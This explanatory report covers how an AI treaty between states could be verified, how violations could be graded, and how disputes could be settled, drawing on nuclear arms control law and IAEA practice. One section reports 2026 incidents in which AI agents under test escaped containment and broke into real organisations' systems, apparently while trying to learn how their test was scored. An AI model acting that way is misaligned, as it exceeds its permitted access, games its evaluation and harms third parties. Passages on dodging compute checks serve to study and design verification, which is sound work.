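# Responding to violations of an AI treaty and settling disputes between states that verify each other

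## AI treaties and the states that would check each other

An AI treaty would be an agreement between states to limit what they, and the companies on their territory, do with the most capable AI systems. As of late November 2026, no states are known to have concluded one that includes inspections. So far there are only proposals, some of them detailed, and a recent and rather limited diplomatic exchange between the United States and China, where most of the leading developers work.

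The proposals rest on reasoning similar to that behind nuclear arms control. Advanced AI might make it easier for terrorists to obtain weapons of mass destruction, or its makers might lose control of it, and either could harm people in other countries. A state that limited its AI development alone would weaken its own AI industry and still face the dangers from other countries' systems. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may refuse to limit themselves unless they can trust that others are doing the same. Between rivals, that trust has to come from verification, which means checking whether each party (each state bound by the agreement) is keeping to it.

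### What an agreement could limit

Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations over data, usually on thousands of specialised chips for several months. They then deploy the model by running copies of it to answer questions or carry out tasks. Treaty rules could apply at either stage. A treaty might cap the size of training runs, or forbid the wide release of a new model until someone has tested whether it helps people build weapons. It might require a halt to work on a model whose risks nobody can manage, or oblige states to disclose every large model they have. Baker and colleagues add possible rules on military models and on sharing access to the best systems. They observe that these different rules are difficult to check for much the same reason, which is that whoever checks them must first establish which models, data and code a state actually used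 before testing any of them.

The usual measure is compute, the processing that AI chips do, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Compute is practical to track because the chips are expensive and specialised, their supply chain runs through a few firms, and a frontier developer needs thousands of them in buildings that use a lot of power. Electricity and algorithms also matter to AI, but they are harder to track because electricity has many other uses and an algorithm can be stored on a memory stick.

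In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers think superhuman AI would probably cause human extinction, published what appears to be the most detailed draft treaty so far. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would bar anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it can be done safely, which could take decades. The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. The limit is strict enough that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took roughly four times the permitted maximum. Anyone who owns more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, has to keep it in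 a monitored facility. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, governs the agreement, and a technical body coordinates the restrictions and the checks. Enforcement ranges from diplomatic pressure to disrupting a forbidden project. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

A limit set in FLOP also becomes less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of capability to a third every year. At that pace, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, which is below the level at which the draft requires any approval. The draft therefore also restricts research into algorithms, although research is much harder to monitor than a data center. Baker and colleagues point out that proving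 a training run stayed under a limit doesn't show whether the limit was set at the right level. A party could therefore comply with a compute limit and still alarm its rivals.

### How chips, data centres and staff could be checked

A verifier, the state or body doing a check, must establish that the inspected party's declared computing is what it claims to be, and that the party has no undeclared large-scale computing, whether in a hidden data centre or in unexplained hours on known machines. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of evidence. Chips could carry security features that log traces of what they run. Devices on the cabling could intercept the data that chips exchange, so that the verifier can compare it with the declared job. Sensors such as power meters could show whether a data centre did more work than its declared jobs require, while trusted computers re-run samples of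 those jobs. The other three layers depend on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and the ordinary work of intelligence agencies. In principle, any one layer could verify compliance alone if fully built, and using several would guard against the failure of any one. States could begin interviews and whistleblower programmes with little preparation, though nobody knows how well these would work against a small group of loyal accomplices. The hardware layers need substantial research first, and until then a determined state could probably get round them. All six layers suit large-scale activity, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for months, and most would struggle to detect a small deployment of a powerful model.

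### Inspection by rivals, inspection by an institution

The parties to a treaty can inspect each other, which is called reciprocal verification, or they can use an international inspectorate, a standing body that works for all of them. The classic case of reciprocal verification is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. Under it, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. International inspectorates include the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has around 100 staff to enforce the ban on chemical weapons.

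Whether states inspect each other or have an institution do it has depended heavily on how many states are party to the treaty. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre covering 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties did their own inspecting 95% of the time. Institutions supplied the inspectors 47.4% of the time in multilateral treaties and 4.9% of the time in bilateral ones. These look like shares of mechanisms, since 33 treaties are too few to yield a figure of 4.9%, whereas 3 of 61 bilateral mechanisms and 18 of 38 multilateral ones would match the reported figures. If so, a treaty with a dozen inspection clauses counts for more than a treaty with one. The figures also cover only what negotiators wrote into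 the treaties, and don't measure which kind of inspector caught more cheating.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute the pattern to the difficulty of coordination, since two states can manage mutual inspection but hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to organise. They add that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated, which may matter more for handling disputes. Under reciprocal verification, the accuser is a competitor with its own reasons to accuse. The accused state knows this, and its own inspectors in the accuser's facilities can look for something to complain about in return.

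For a multilateral AI treaty, they recommend a new inspectorate that relies mainly on continuous monitoring and visits sites when something looks wrong. Institutions have used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other, which supports that design. Staffing the inspectorate would be difficult because inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI developer may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate also wouldn't replace states' own monitoring. States have long watched each other with satellites and other intelligence tools, and all ten clauses in the database that forbid interference with such tools are in bilateral treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect states to keep doing some of the monitoring of AI compute themselves, too.

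A first agreement between the United States and China would have a bilateral structure, even if other countries joined later, and mutual inspection has been nearly universal in agreements of that kind. The MIRI draft combines a central technical body with special provision for the United States and China to verify compliance independently, on the assumption that neither will trust anyone else's findings.

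The analogy with missiles is limited, however, because inspecting AI requires more judgment. Inspectors can check whether a banned missile is present, but a cluster of chips can train a medical model one month and a cyberweapon the next. AI inspectors will therefore often have to judge what a system can do, and two competent inspectors may disagree. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also estimate that AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months, while the chemical weapons protocols of 1997 have largely held.

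### The diplomatic position in November 2026

Talks on AI safety were among the main results of the May 2026 summit in Beijing between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Officials held a first AI dialogue in September (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two leaders named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for the technology. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The leaders also agreed on a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents, but the announcement did not specify when it would start, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would share, according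 to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

Nothing announced in September limits anyone's AI development, so there is nothing yet to verify or enforce. Even the incident channel needs groundwork. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China technology analyst Paul Triolo said both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government notifies the other. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thought the September results might already be close to the most the two countries' relationship allows.

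Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that the two sides would advance the dialogue there, aiming to share good practice in testing advanced models and set up a direct line for incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The day after the meeting, Bessent announced that they had agreed not to launch any major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no detail on what these would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. Neither outlet mentions a separate session of the Dialogue, so it is unclear whether officials held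 the exchange promised for November or the summit replaced it.

China's account of the meeting is more guarded. Its foreign ministry spoke of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control but named no limit on military systems, as the Czech site Volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* observed. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that they have yet to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. If one side accused the other of breaking this understanding, the two would first have to argue about what they had agreed to.

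Researchers have gone further than the governments. Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, a group of twelve that included Chinese and Western scholars published a joint study through the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how broad goals for AI could become concrete claims that a second country can check. They discuss three complementary ways of checking, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They say the mechanisms vary in maturity, and they call for more testing before anyone settles on practical arrangements. The study commits neither government to anything, but it suggests that specialists on both sides can at least discuss verification in common terms.

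### After a check fails

Suppose the two countries did conclude an agreement, and American inspectors at a Chinese data centre took power readings well above what its declared work would explain. The inspectors would then have an anomaly, an unexplained observation that does not match the declaration. The cause could be a prohibited training run, a badly calibrated meter, or a civilian job that someone forgot to declare. Further investigation might lead to a finding, a formal conclusion about whether China complied, and China might then deny the finding.

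Most of the technical research does not cover how to respond to a violation. Baker and colleagues treat verification as the detection of non-compliance, after which someone still has to penalise or stop the violator. In nuclear non-proliferation, the IAEA likewise verifies compliance and refers apparent violations to states, chiefly through the UN Security Council. Two rivals that inspect each other have nobody to refer a case to unless they create such a body in advance, and each can use its veto to block action in the Security Council.

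The American government in this example could wait, but if the run was real, China would use the time to pull ahead, perhaps with a system that neither country can control. The American government could instead suspend its own limits at once. But if the meter was faulty, the United States would be breaking an agreement that China had fully kept, and China would have little reason to keep observing it alone.

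## Kinds and severities of noncompliance

The American government's response to those power readings should depend on what caused them. If an agreement put a civilian computing job that someone forgot to declare in the same category as a secret training run, its parties would be pushed either to overreact to oversights or to excuse cheating. *Compliance and Enforcement* (Hoffberger-Pippan, Jakob and Klymova, 2025) describes compliance as a continuum from full observance through minor infractions to significant breaches. It adds that some states fall short because they lack the capacity to comply, some because they read an ambiguous text differently in good faith, and some because they cheat.

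### Anomalies, violations and material breach

An anomaly such as those readings isn't a violation. In a system that meters hundreds of buildings, most anomalies will probably have ordinary causes. Once investigators know the cause, they can ask which duty, if any, the party broke.

A procedural violation breaks a duty that makes checking possible, such as declaring a data centre on time, keeping logs or letting inspectors in. A substantive violation breaks the limit itself, for instance through a training run above the permitted size. Dunworth (2019) makes much the same distinction in *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties*. Under the chemical weapons ban, states have a primary obligation not to use the weapons and secondary obligations such as sending the treaty's organisation certain information by a deadline.

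Procedural violations are usually milder than others, but the kind of violation doesn't determine how severe it is. Inspectors will rarely witness a breach of a compute limit directly, so they infer from declarations, logs and meter readings whether a party has kept to the limit. If a party withholds all of these, inspectors have no basis for judging whether it has complied.

In the general law of treaties, the category of material breach determines when one party's violation can release the others. Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) recognises two forms. The first is "a repudiation of the treaty not sanctioned by the present Convention", as when a party announces without any legal ground that it is no longer bound. The second is a breach of any rule that is "essential" to what the treaty is meant to achieve.

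In a bilateral treaty, a material breach entitles the other party to invoke it as a ground for ending the treaty or suspending all or part of it. In a treaty with more members, the others can do the same if they all agree, and a party that the breach specially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any party may also suspend its own obligations towards everyone if the breach radically changes every party's position. The drafters included that rule with disarmament treaties in mind, because a state whose rival has begun to arm cannot protect itself while it is still bound to the other members not to arm. A treaty limiting AI training would be similar, because a country can't limit the size of its models towards some states but not others.

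China is a party to the Convention. The United States signed it in 1970 but never ratified it. However, the International Court of Justice has treated Article 60 as largely a statement of customary law, which also binds states that have not joined the Convention.

Under this wording, whether a breach is material depends on the importance of the provision violated, not the size of the breach. Read literally, it makes a training run 1% over the cap a material breach, because the whole agreement rests on the cap. The International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that drafted the Convention, didn't intend this. Its commentary in *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) records unanimous agreement that only serious breaches should justify ending or suspending a treaty. But the Convention's text contains no such threshold, and lawyers still disagree about whether to read one into it.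 Ceylon objected in 1967, before the Convention was adopted, that it would often be hard to determine whether a breach was material, in a comment preserved by AALCO, an organisation of Asian and African states.

The Commission also explained that it chose "material" over "fundamental" because "fundamental" might have suggested that violating an ancillary provision could never count as such a breach, even if a state had joined the treaty only because of that provision. Inspection clauses in an AI treaty would be an example, since neither rival would accept a cap without them. A procedural violation can therefore be a material breach, while a small violation of a substantive rule arguably should not be.

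Even a material breach does not end a treaty by itself. The Commission observed that states had often alleged a violation as a pretext for leaving a treaty, and it held that a state cannot simply allege a breach and declare the treaty over. Under Article 65 of the Convention, a party must notify the others of what it intends to do and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months for objections. If anyone objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. Three months is a long wait under an AI treaty, because a large training run may take little more than that. But under Article 45, a state that learns of a breach and carries on as though nothing had happened can lose the right to invoke it, so a government that wants to overlook a first offence would be wise to protest in writing anyway.

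Negotiators can avoid much of this trouble because Article 60 does not override a treaty's own provisions on breach. An AI agreement could list the violations that count as material, set a minimum size for each, and fix a shorter timetable.

### Intention, repetition and reversibility

An inadvertent violation still breaches the treaty, but it is a much weaker basis than a deliberate one for predicting what the violator will do next. Investigators usually have to infer intent from conduct. If a developer miscounted its operations, its logs will show the mistake, whereas altered logs suggest that someone knew about the violation.

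Repetition can change the meaning of acts that look harmless one at a time. Several late declarations in a row might come from an overworked agency, or from a government testing how much its rival will tolerate. Some violations are visible only across a series of acts. A developer could build one model through 101 consecutive runs, each just under the 10²² FLOP at which the MIRI draft begins to require approval, and exceed the draft's absolute limit of 10²⁴ in total.

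Some violations can be undone more completely than others. A party can submit a missing declaration or switch off an undeclared cluster. Training a forbidden model is harder to undo, because the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) fit on a few drives, and an inspector who watches one copy being deleted cannot tell whether others exist. If the developer has published the weights, nobody can recall them. The researchers also keep what they learned about how to train the model.

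### When a company's act counts as the state's

An AI treaty would bind states, but companies train most of the leading models. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility do not, by default, attribute the conduct of private persons to the state. Nationality or a registered address is not enough to change that.

Article 4, by contrast, treats anything a state organ does as an act of the state, whether the organ is a ministry or a town council. Article 7 extends this to officials who exceed their authority or disobey instructions, so long as they act in an official capacity. The Commission's main illustration is the Caire case, in which two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French national, took him to a barracks and shot him. Mexico was responsible even though nobody had authorised the killing, because the officers had used their official status and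 the means that came with it. If a military laboratory ran a prohibited training job against orders, its government would still be responsible.

For private companies, the central rule is Article 8, which attributes conduct to a state when the people involved act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Mačák, writing about cyber operations, argues that these are three separate standards, and the Commission agrees that any one of them suffices. The threshold is high. In its judgment on American support for the contra rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that heavy subsidies and general dependence did not make the rebels' acts attributable to the United States, which would have needed effective control over the particular operations. A tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later applied a looser test of "overall control", though the Commission notes that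 the tribunal was deciding a different legal question. A state-owned company normally counts as separate from the state unless it exercises public powers or the state uses its stake to bring about the result in question.

A Chinese developer's forbidden training run would therefore not count as an act of China just because the developer had cheap electricity, subsidised chips or the government as a shareholder. A defence contract for other work would not make the United States responsible for an American developer's run. In either country, the run would be an act of the state if the government had instructed the developer to train that particular model. A government could also become responsible afterwards, because Article 11 covers private conduct that a state adopts as its own. If officials discovered a forbidden model and used it instead of having it destroyed, the state would probably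 have adopted the developer's conduct.

Where none of these rules applies, a state can still be responsible for failing to prevent what happened. The Commission gives the example of private individuals seizing an embassy. The host state is responsible if it failed to take the necessary steps to protect the embassy or regain control of it, but not for the seizure itself. For AI, those steps would presumably include licensing large clusters, monitoring them and making forbidden runs a crime. Dunworth explains that the chemical weapons ban already requires its members to pass criminal laws against what it prohibits.

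This is a problem between rivals, because instructions are easy to give in private and very hard for a foreign inspector to prove. Each side would suspect the other of letting its companies cheat. The Commission's rules apply only where states have made no specific undertaking, so the treaty could have each party guarantee that no one on its territory will exceed the limit. A company's forbidden run would then put the state in violation whether or not officials knew of it, and their knowledge would affect only how severe the violation was.

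### The AI agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. OpenAI was supposed to have isolated the agents. METR (August 2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency (July 2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

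No government is known to have ordered any of this. If one of the targets had been a Chinese ministry, its security staff would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders working from the servers of a leading American developer. If the explanation had then taken as many months as passed between April and Anthropic's disclosure, China would have had to decide how to respond long before learning that the intrusion was an accident.

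The Commission's 2001 articles are about persons and groups and were not written with autonomous software in mind. The simplest approach is to treat the agents' actions as those of the company that ran them. The intrusion would then be private conduct, and the United States would be answerable only if it had failed to take necessary precautions. In July, American officials might have argued that they had no reason to expect the intrusion. That argument became weaker in September, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also probed US government sites (Associated Press, September 2026, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*). If a government institute had been running the same test, Article 7 would probably make the intrusion an act of the state, even though nobody there intended it.

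Whether such an incident would violate an AI treaty depends on what the treaty limits. A cap on training compute would not cover break-ins. If the parties had promised to keep models under test contained, the escape would be an inadvertent substantive violation by a company, and a long delay in reporting it would be a separate procedural violation. The victim would also have to take the explanation on trust, and a state that had ordered an attack through a company would be just as likely to call it a test that went wrong.

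### South Korea in 2004 and Iran in 2005

South Korea gave a similar explanation in a nuclear case. In 2004 it told the IAEA about experiments that it should have declared years earlier, and said the researchers had acted without the government's knowledge. Scientists had separated a tiny amount of plutonium in 1982 and used lasers to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium in 2000. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the experiments came to light in South Korea's own declarations under its new Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA more information and access.

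Iran's case was before the IAEA's 35-state Board of Governors at the same time. Iran had kept an ambitious nuclear programme secret for almost two decades. In *IAEA Considers Action on Countries' Failure to Report Nuclear Activities* (2004), Voice of America reported that the Board would discuss whether to send both cases to the UN Security Council.

The Board issued a statement about South Korea but did not find it in noncompliance or refer it to the Security Council. In the chairman's conclusion of 26 November 2004 (IAEA, 2004), the Board agreed that the failure to report was "of serious concern". It also noted that the quantities of material were not significant and that there was no indication the experiments had continued, and it welcomed South Korea's corrective actions. In September 2005, however, the Board voted 22 to 1, with 12 abstentions, that Iran's many failures and breaches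 constituted noncompliance. It reported Iran to the Security Council early in 2006, and sanctions followed.

Critics saw favouritism towards an American ally. In *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009), Global Issues pointed out that South Korean enrichment had reached 77%, close to the level usual in weapons. The article faulted the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, for repeating Seoul's explanation without comment and not asking whether the work had a military purpose. There was also evidence of obstruction. According to Dawn, South Korea had refused repeated requests to take samples at some facilities, and had not acknowledged the plutonium experiment despite repeated questions about plutonium particles. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pattern Seen in S. Korea* also reported three undeclared facilities, and claims by people familiar with the investigation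 that researchers had tried to block inspections and cover up evidence. South Korea also lobbied hard against a referral.

The replies rest mostly on scale and on what happened after discovery. The IAEA treats about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough to make a bomb. South Korea's 200 milligrams was less than a hundred-thousandth of that, while Iran was building an industrial capacity. South Korea had also stopped its experiments, and it tightened its controls on nuclear material. ElBaradei said in his *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors* that Iran's past concealment had created a "confidence deficit", which only active cooperation and full transparency could repair. Iran had nearly two years in which to avoid a formal finding. An IAEA report set out its main failures in November 2003, and the Board acted only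 after Iran resumed converting uranium in August 2005.

These differences justify treating South Korea more gently, but the Board more likely avoided the word "noncompliance" because the IAEA's Statute obliges it to report noncompliance to the Security Council. A small, discontinued failure to declare nuclear material is still a failure to comply. Seoul's claim that the government knew nothing does little to change that, because the duty to declare belonged to the state. The Board had only one word available, and using it had a heavy consequence, so it had to choose between overstating a modest violation and not naming it.

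The choice also caused problems outside Vienna. North Korea demanded that the South's experiments be on the agenda before it would agree to more talks about its own nuclear programme, according to a Reuters report in Business Recorder (2004). It would be better for an AI treaty to let its members formally record a violation and then decide separately how serious it was. The decision would still be political, since states, not technical staff, determine noncompliance, as Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues note. But even if members judged a violation leniently, it would be on record if the state did the same thing again.

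### What severity should measure

The South Korean and Iranian cases suggest grading a violation partly by the danger it creates and partly by how the violator behaves. For AI, danger would mean how much capability the party gained and how much the violation shortened its breakout time. Breakout time is how long a party would need, after starting to violate, to gain the advantage that the agreement is meant to prevent. Conduct would mean how far the party hid the violation and how well it cooperated once someone found it.

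Two undeclared clusters may break the same clause but leave rivals very different amounts of time to react, depending on how many chips each contains. An H100 chip carries out roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in a well-run training job. At that rate, 16 of them would take about five years to reach the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. A hidden cluster of 10,000 would take about three days, and could train a model at a hundred times the cap in less than ten months.

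Danger and conduct shouldn't be added into a single score. A government that apologises and gives inspectors full access may still have a model on its territory that could help someone build a weapon. A clumsy attempt to hide a tiny training run creates almost no danger, but it shows that the party's declarations are unreliable. The danger should determine what has to happen to the model and the chips, and how fast, while the conduct should determine how much extra checking the party has to accept. The table applies both measures to six invented cases and gives each an overall grade.

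| Example | Kind of violation | Danger | Conduct | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company declares a new data centre two weeks late, and the declaration is accurate | Procedural | None | No concealment; the company corrects it unprompted | Minor |
| An operator forgets to declare a large weather-forecasting job, and a power meter reveals it | Procedural | None from this job, though the same gap could hide a training run | The operator hands over intact logs | Minor, or moderate if repeated |
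| A company miscounts and trains a model 3% beyond the cap | Substantive, inadvertent | Very small | Company and state report it and delete the model | Moderate |
| A company's agents escape from a test and enter computers in the other country | Substantive if the treaty requires containment; inadvertent | Little capability gained, but the victim may take it for an attack | Depends on how soon the state explains | Moderate with a prompt report, serious without one |
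| A company secretly trains a model at ten times the cap, and its government finds out | Substantive, deliberate, by a company | Large, since copies of the weights may survive | The company hid the run; the government reports it and admits inspectors | Serious |
| A state builds an undeclared data centre and trains a model at a hundred times the cap | Substantive and procedural, deliberate, by the state | Very large, with months of warning lost | The state planned the concealment from the start | Grave, and a material breach |

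Several of these grades could change with one further fact. If the government in the fifth case kept the seized model for its own use, it would have adopted the violation, and the case would get the same grade as the hidden data centre. Article 60 is most likely to mislead in the case of the 3% overrun, because a hostile government could call the overrun a material breach and the literal text would support that claim.

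The measures have weaknesses. Operation counts are only a rough guide to capability, so a serious assessment would involve testing the model itself, which the inspected party may refuse. Concealment can be hard to tell from ordinary commercial secrecy, because companies routinely hide their training runs from competitors. A cheating state might also use published grades to keep each of a series of violations just short of serious, so repeated moderate violations would have to count as a serious one.

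### When a party refuses access

Suppose the American inspectors ask to enter one hall of the Chinese data centre and China refuses. The refusal can't go in the table, because nobody outside knows how dangerous the activity in the hall is. The hall could house a forbidden training run, or a military system that the treaty doesn't cover and that China is entitled to keep secret.

Baker and colleagues mention two ways of handling a refusal. The parties could define it as a procedural violation, or presume that it indicates a substantive one, as states do in nuclear non-proliferation. According to the record of the International Law Commission's *692nd meeting* (1963), an early draft of the Vienna Convention listed a comparable refusal, refusing to submit to an agreed arbitration or court settlement, as an example of material breach. The final text contains no such example.

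Iraq shows that it is unsafe to assume either that obstruction hides a serious violation or that it doesn't. In 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots to stop inspectors from following trucks that carried uranium enrichment equipment. The Security Council declared Iraq's lack of cooperation a material breach of its disarmament obligations, and Iraq was indeed hiding a nuclear weapons programme. The obstruction looked much the same in 2002, when the Council again found Iraq in material breach, in part for failing to cooperate with inspectors. But after the invasion of 2003, American investigators found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

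A guilty party will refuse an inspection whenever the penalty for refusing is lower than the penalty for what the inspectors would find. If a refusal counts only as a procedural lapse, every serious violator will choose it. An innocent party will refuse whenever its secrets are worth more to it than avoiding the penalty. If a refusal counts as proof of a grave violation, each rival can ask to see the other's most sensitive laboratories and force it to choose between exposing them and accepting a false verdict. Changing the penalty alone therefore reduces one problem but worsens the other.

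Making inspection less damaging to an innocent party avoids that trade. Under managed access, the inspected party shrouds equipment unrelated to compliance and lets inspectors check only the disputed point. This helps a state with a legitimate secret a good deal, but not a state hiding a violation, because the violation is what the inspectors are checking for. A party that refuses entry but offers another way to answer the question, perhaps sealed power meters or a chip count by a neutral team, has behaved quite differently from one that rejects every alternative.

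A refusal could therefore begin as a procedural violation and become more serious as time passes and the party turns down reasonable alternatives. How quickly it becomes more serious should depend on what the site could contain. If the site could hold only sixteen chips, the parties would have years to negotiate. With enough power for 10,000 chips, a training run could pass the cap within days and reach a hundred times the cap within months. A party could still exploit the delay by offering one inadequate alternative after another, so the treaty would need to list acceptable alternatives in advance. Each side would have an incentive to keep that list reasonable, since its own military laboratories would be subject to the same rule.

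## How certain a finding must be

Sealed power meters, chip counts and re-run jobs can all miss a violation or raise a false alarm, even when both sides accept them in good faith. A government that receives an alarm therefore still has to estimate how likely it is that the other party broke the agreement, which depends on more than the accuracy of the check.

### What one alarm is worth

Suppose a verifier checks every large data centre once a month. The check raises an alarm 80% of the time when a party is violating the agreement (its detection probability) and 5% of the time when the party is complying. Suppose also that 2% of checks are at sites with a violation. These numbers are invented, but a test with these error rates would be fairly good.

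Out of 1,000 checks, 20 would then involve a violation, and 16 of those would raise an alarm. Of the other 980 checks, 49 would raise a false alarm. Only 16 of the 65 alarms, about 25%, would be real, because compliant sites so heavily outnumber non-compliant ones.

Bayes' rule gives the answer for any set of numbers, and it is simplest in the form of odds:

odds after an alarm = odds before it × (detection probability ÷ false alarm rate)

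In the example, the odds of a violation start at 1 to 49. Dividing the 80% detection rate by the 5% false-alarm rate gives 16, so one alarm raises the odds to 16 to 49. A second alarm, from an independent check of the same quality, multiplies them by 16 again, to 256 to 49, a probability of about 84%. A third would raise the probability to about 99%. But a verifier that acts only when two checks agree will catch 64% of violations instead of 80%.

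The 2% is the least reliable number here, because nobody has counted violations of an AI treaty and rivals will start from very different guesses. A government that thought there was a 20% chance of cheating would raise that to 80% after a single alarm, while one that started at 0.2% would raise it to 3%, and both would have reasoned correctly. Governments can hardly negotiate over how much they distrust each other, but their engineers can together measure a check's detection and false alarm rates and agree on those before anyone makes an accusation.

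### Checks that share a flaw

The rise from 25% to 84% depends on the two checks going wrong for unrelated reasons. Suppose that half of the false alarms come from a flaw that sets off both checks at once, such as a mistake in the list of declared jobs that both rely on. The chance of a violation after two alarms is then only about 34%. If the second check just repeats the first, the chance stays at 25%.

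Repeated readings from one instrument can all be wrong for the same reason. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector for the rhythm that training leaves in a data centre's power use. During training, thousands of chips compute together, pause to exchange results, and compute again, roughly once a second. Some permitted jobs can have a similar rhythm, such as running a finished model over a large batch of stored queries. Such a job could set off the detector in every five-minute reading, 288 times a day. After the first few readings, the verifier would learn more by re-running part of the job or asking an engineer about it than from further readings.

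### How the IAEA sets its targets

The IAEA has had to decide how much uncertainty to accept since the 1970s. Its standard agreement with states aims at the timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material, and the agency has put a number on each part of that aim. A significant quantity is roughly what a state would need to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which is far more than South Korea's 200 milligrams.

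The International Atomic Energy Agency bases its timeliness goals on how long a state would need to turn each material into a weapon. Separated plutonium could take days or weeks, so the agency aims to detect its diversion within a month. It allows three months for spent reactor fuel, because a state would first have to extract the plutonium, and a year for natural and low-enriched uranium. In planning inspections, the agency has treated a 90% detection probability as high and accepted 50% or 20% for less sensitive material. It usually keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5%, so that inspectors don't spend their time investigating errors. It has since moved towards adjusting these goals to each state.

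Even in this mature system, measurement sometimes cannot meet the target. Japan designed its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. A 1% measurement error is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. An inspector who relied on a yearly balance and accepted a 5% false alarm rate would have a 95% chance of detecting a loss only if it were at least about 3.3 times that error. That is roughly 264 kilograms, enough for more than thirty bombs. Inspectors at such plants therefore also use cameras, seals and more frequent measurements.

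An AI agreement could set its own quantity of concern in FLOP and derive a detection deadline from it, which would often be much shorter than the IAEA's. Detection within a month would be far too slow for a cluster of 10,000 H100 chips, which could pass the MIRI draft's cap in days. If the parties decided that only a run at ten times the cap was dangerous, the same cluster would need about a month to reach it. The choice of quantity therefore largely determines how fast and how expensive the monitoring has to be.

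### Where AI checks go wrong

One way to look for hidden training is compute accounting, which compares the processing a data centre did with the processing its declared jobs explain. This is difficult because chips rarely work at full speed. Baker and colleagues report that a job can use anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of a chip's theoretical speed.

Suppose a verifier assumes that a declared job used 50% of the chips' maximum speed, but an honest operator managed only 35%. The job then accounts for only 70% of the hours the chips ran, and the other 30% look like hidden computing. If the verifier assumes 35% to avoid such false alarms, a party that secretly reaches 50% can use 30% of its hours for something else. At a site with 10,000 chips, that equals the output of 3,000 chips, which could reach the MIRI cap in under ten days. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help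 honest operators run their jobs more efficiently, which would narrow the gap but also give a rival useful know-how.

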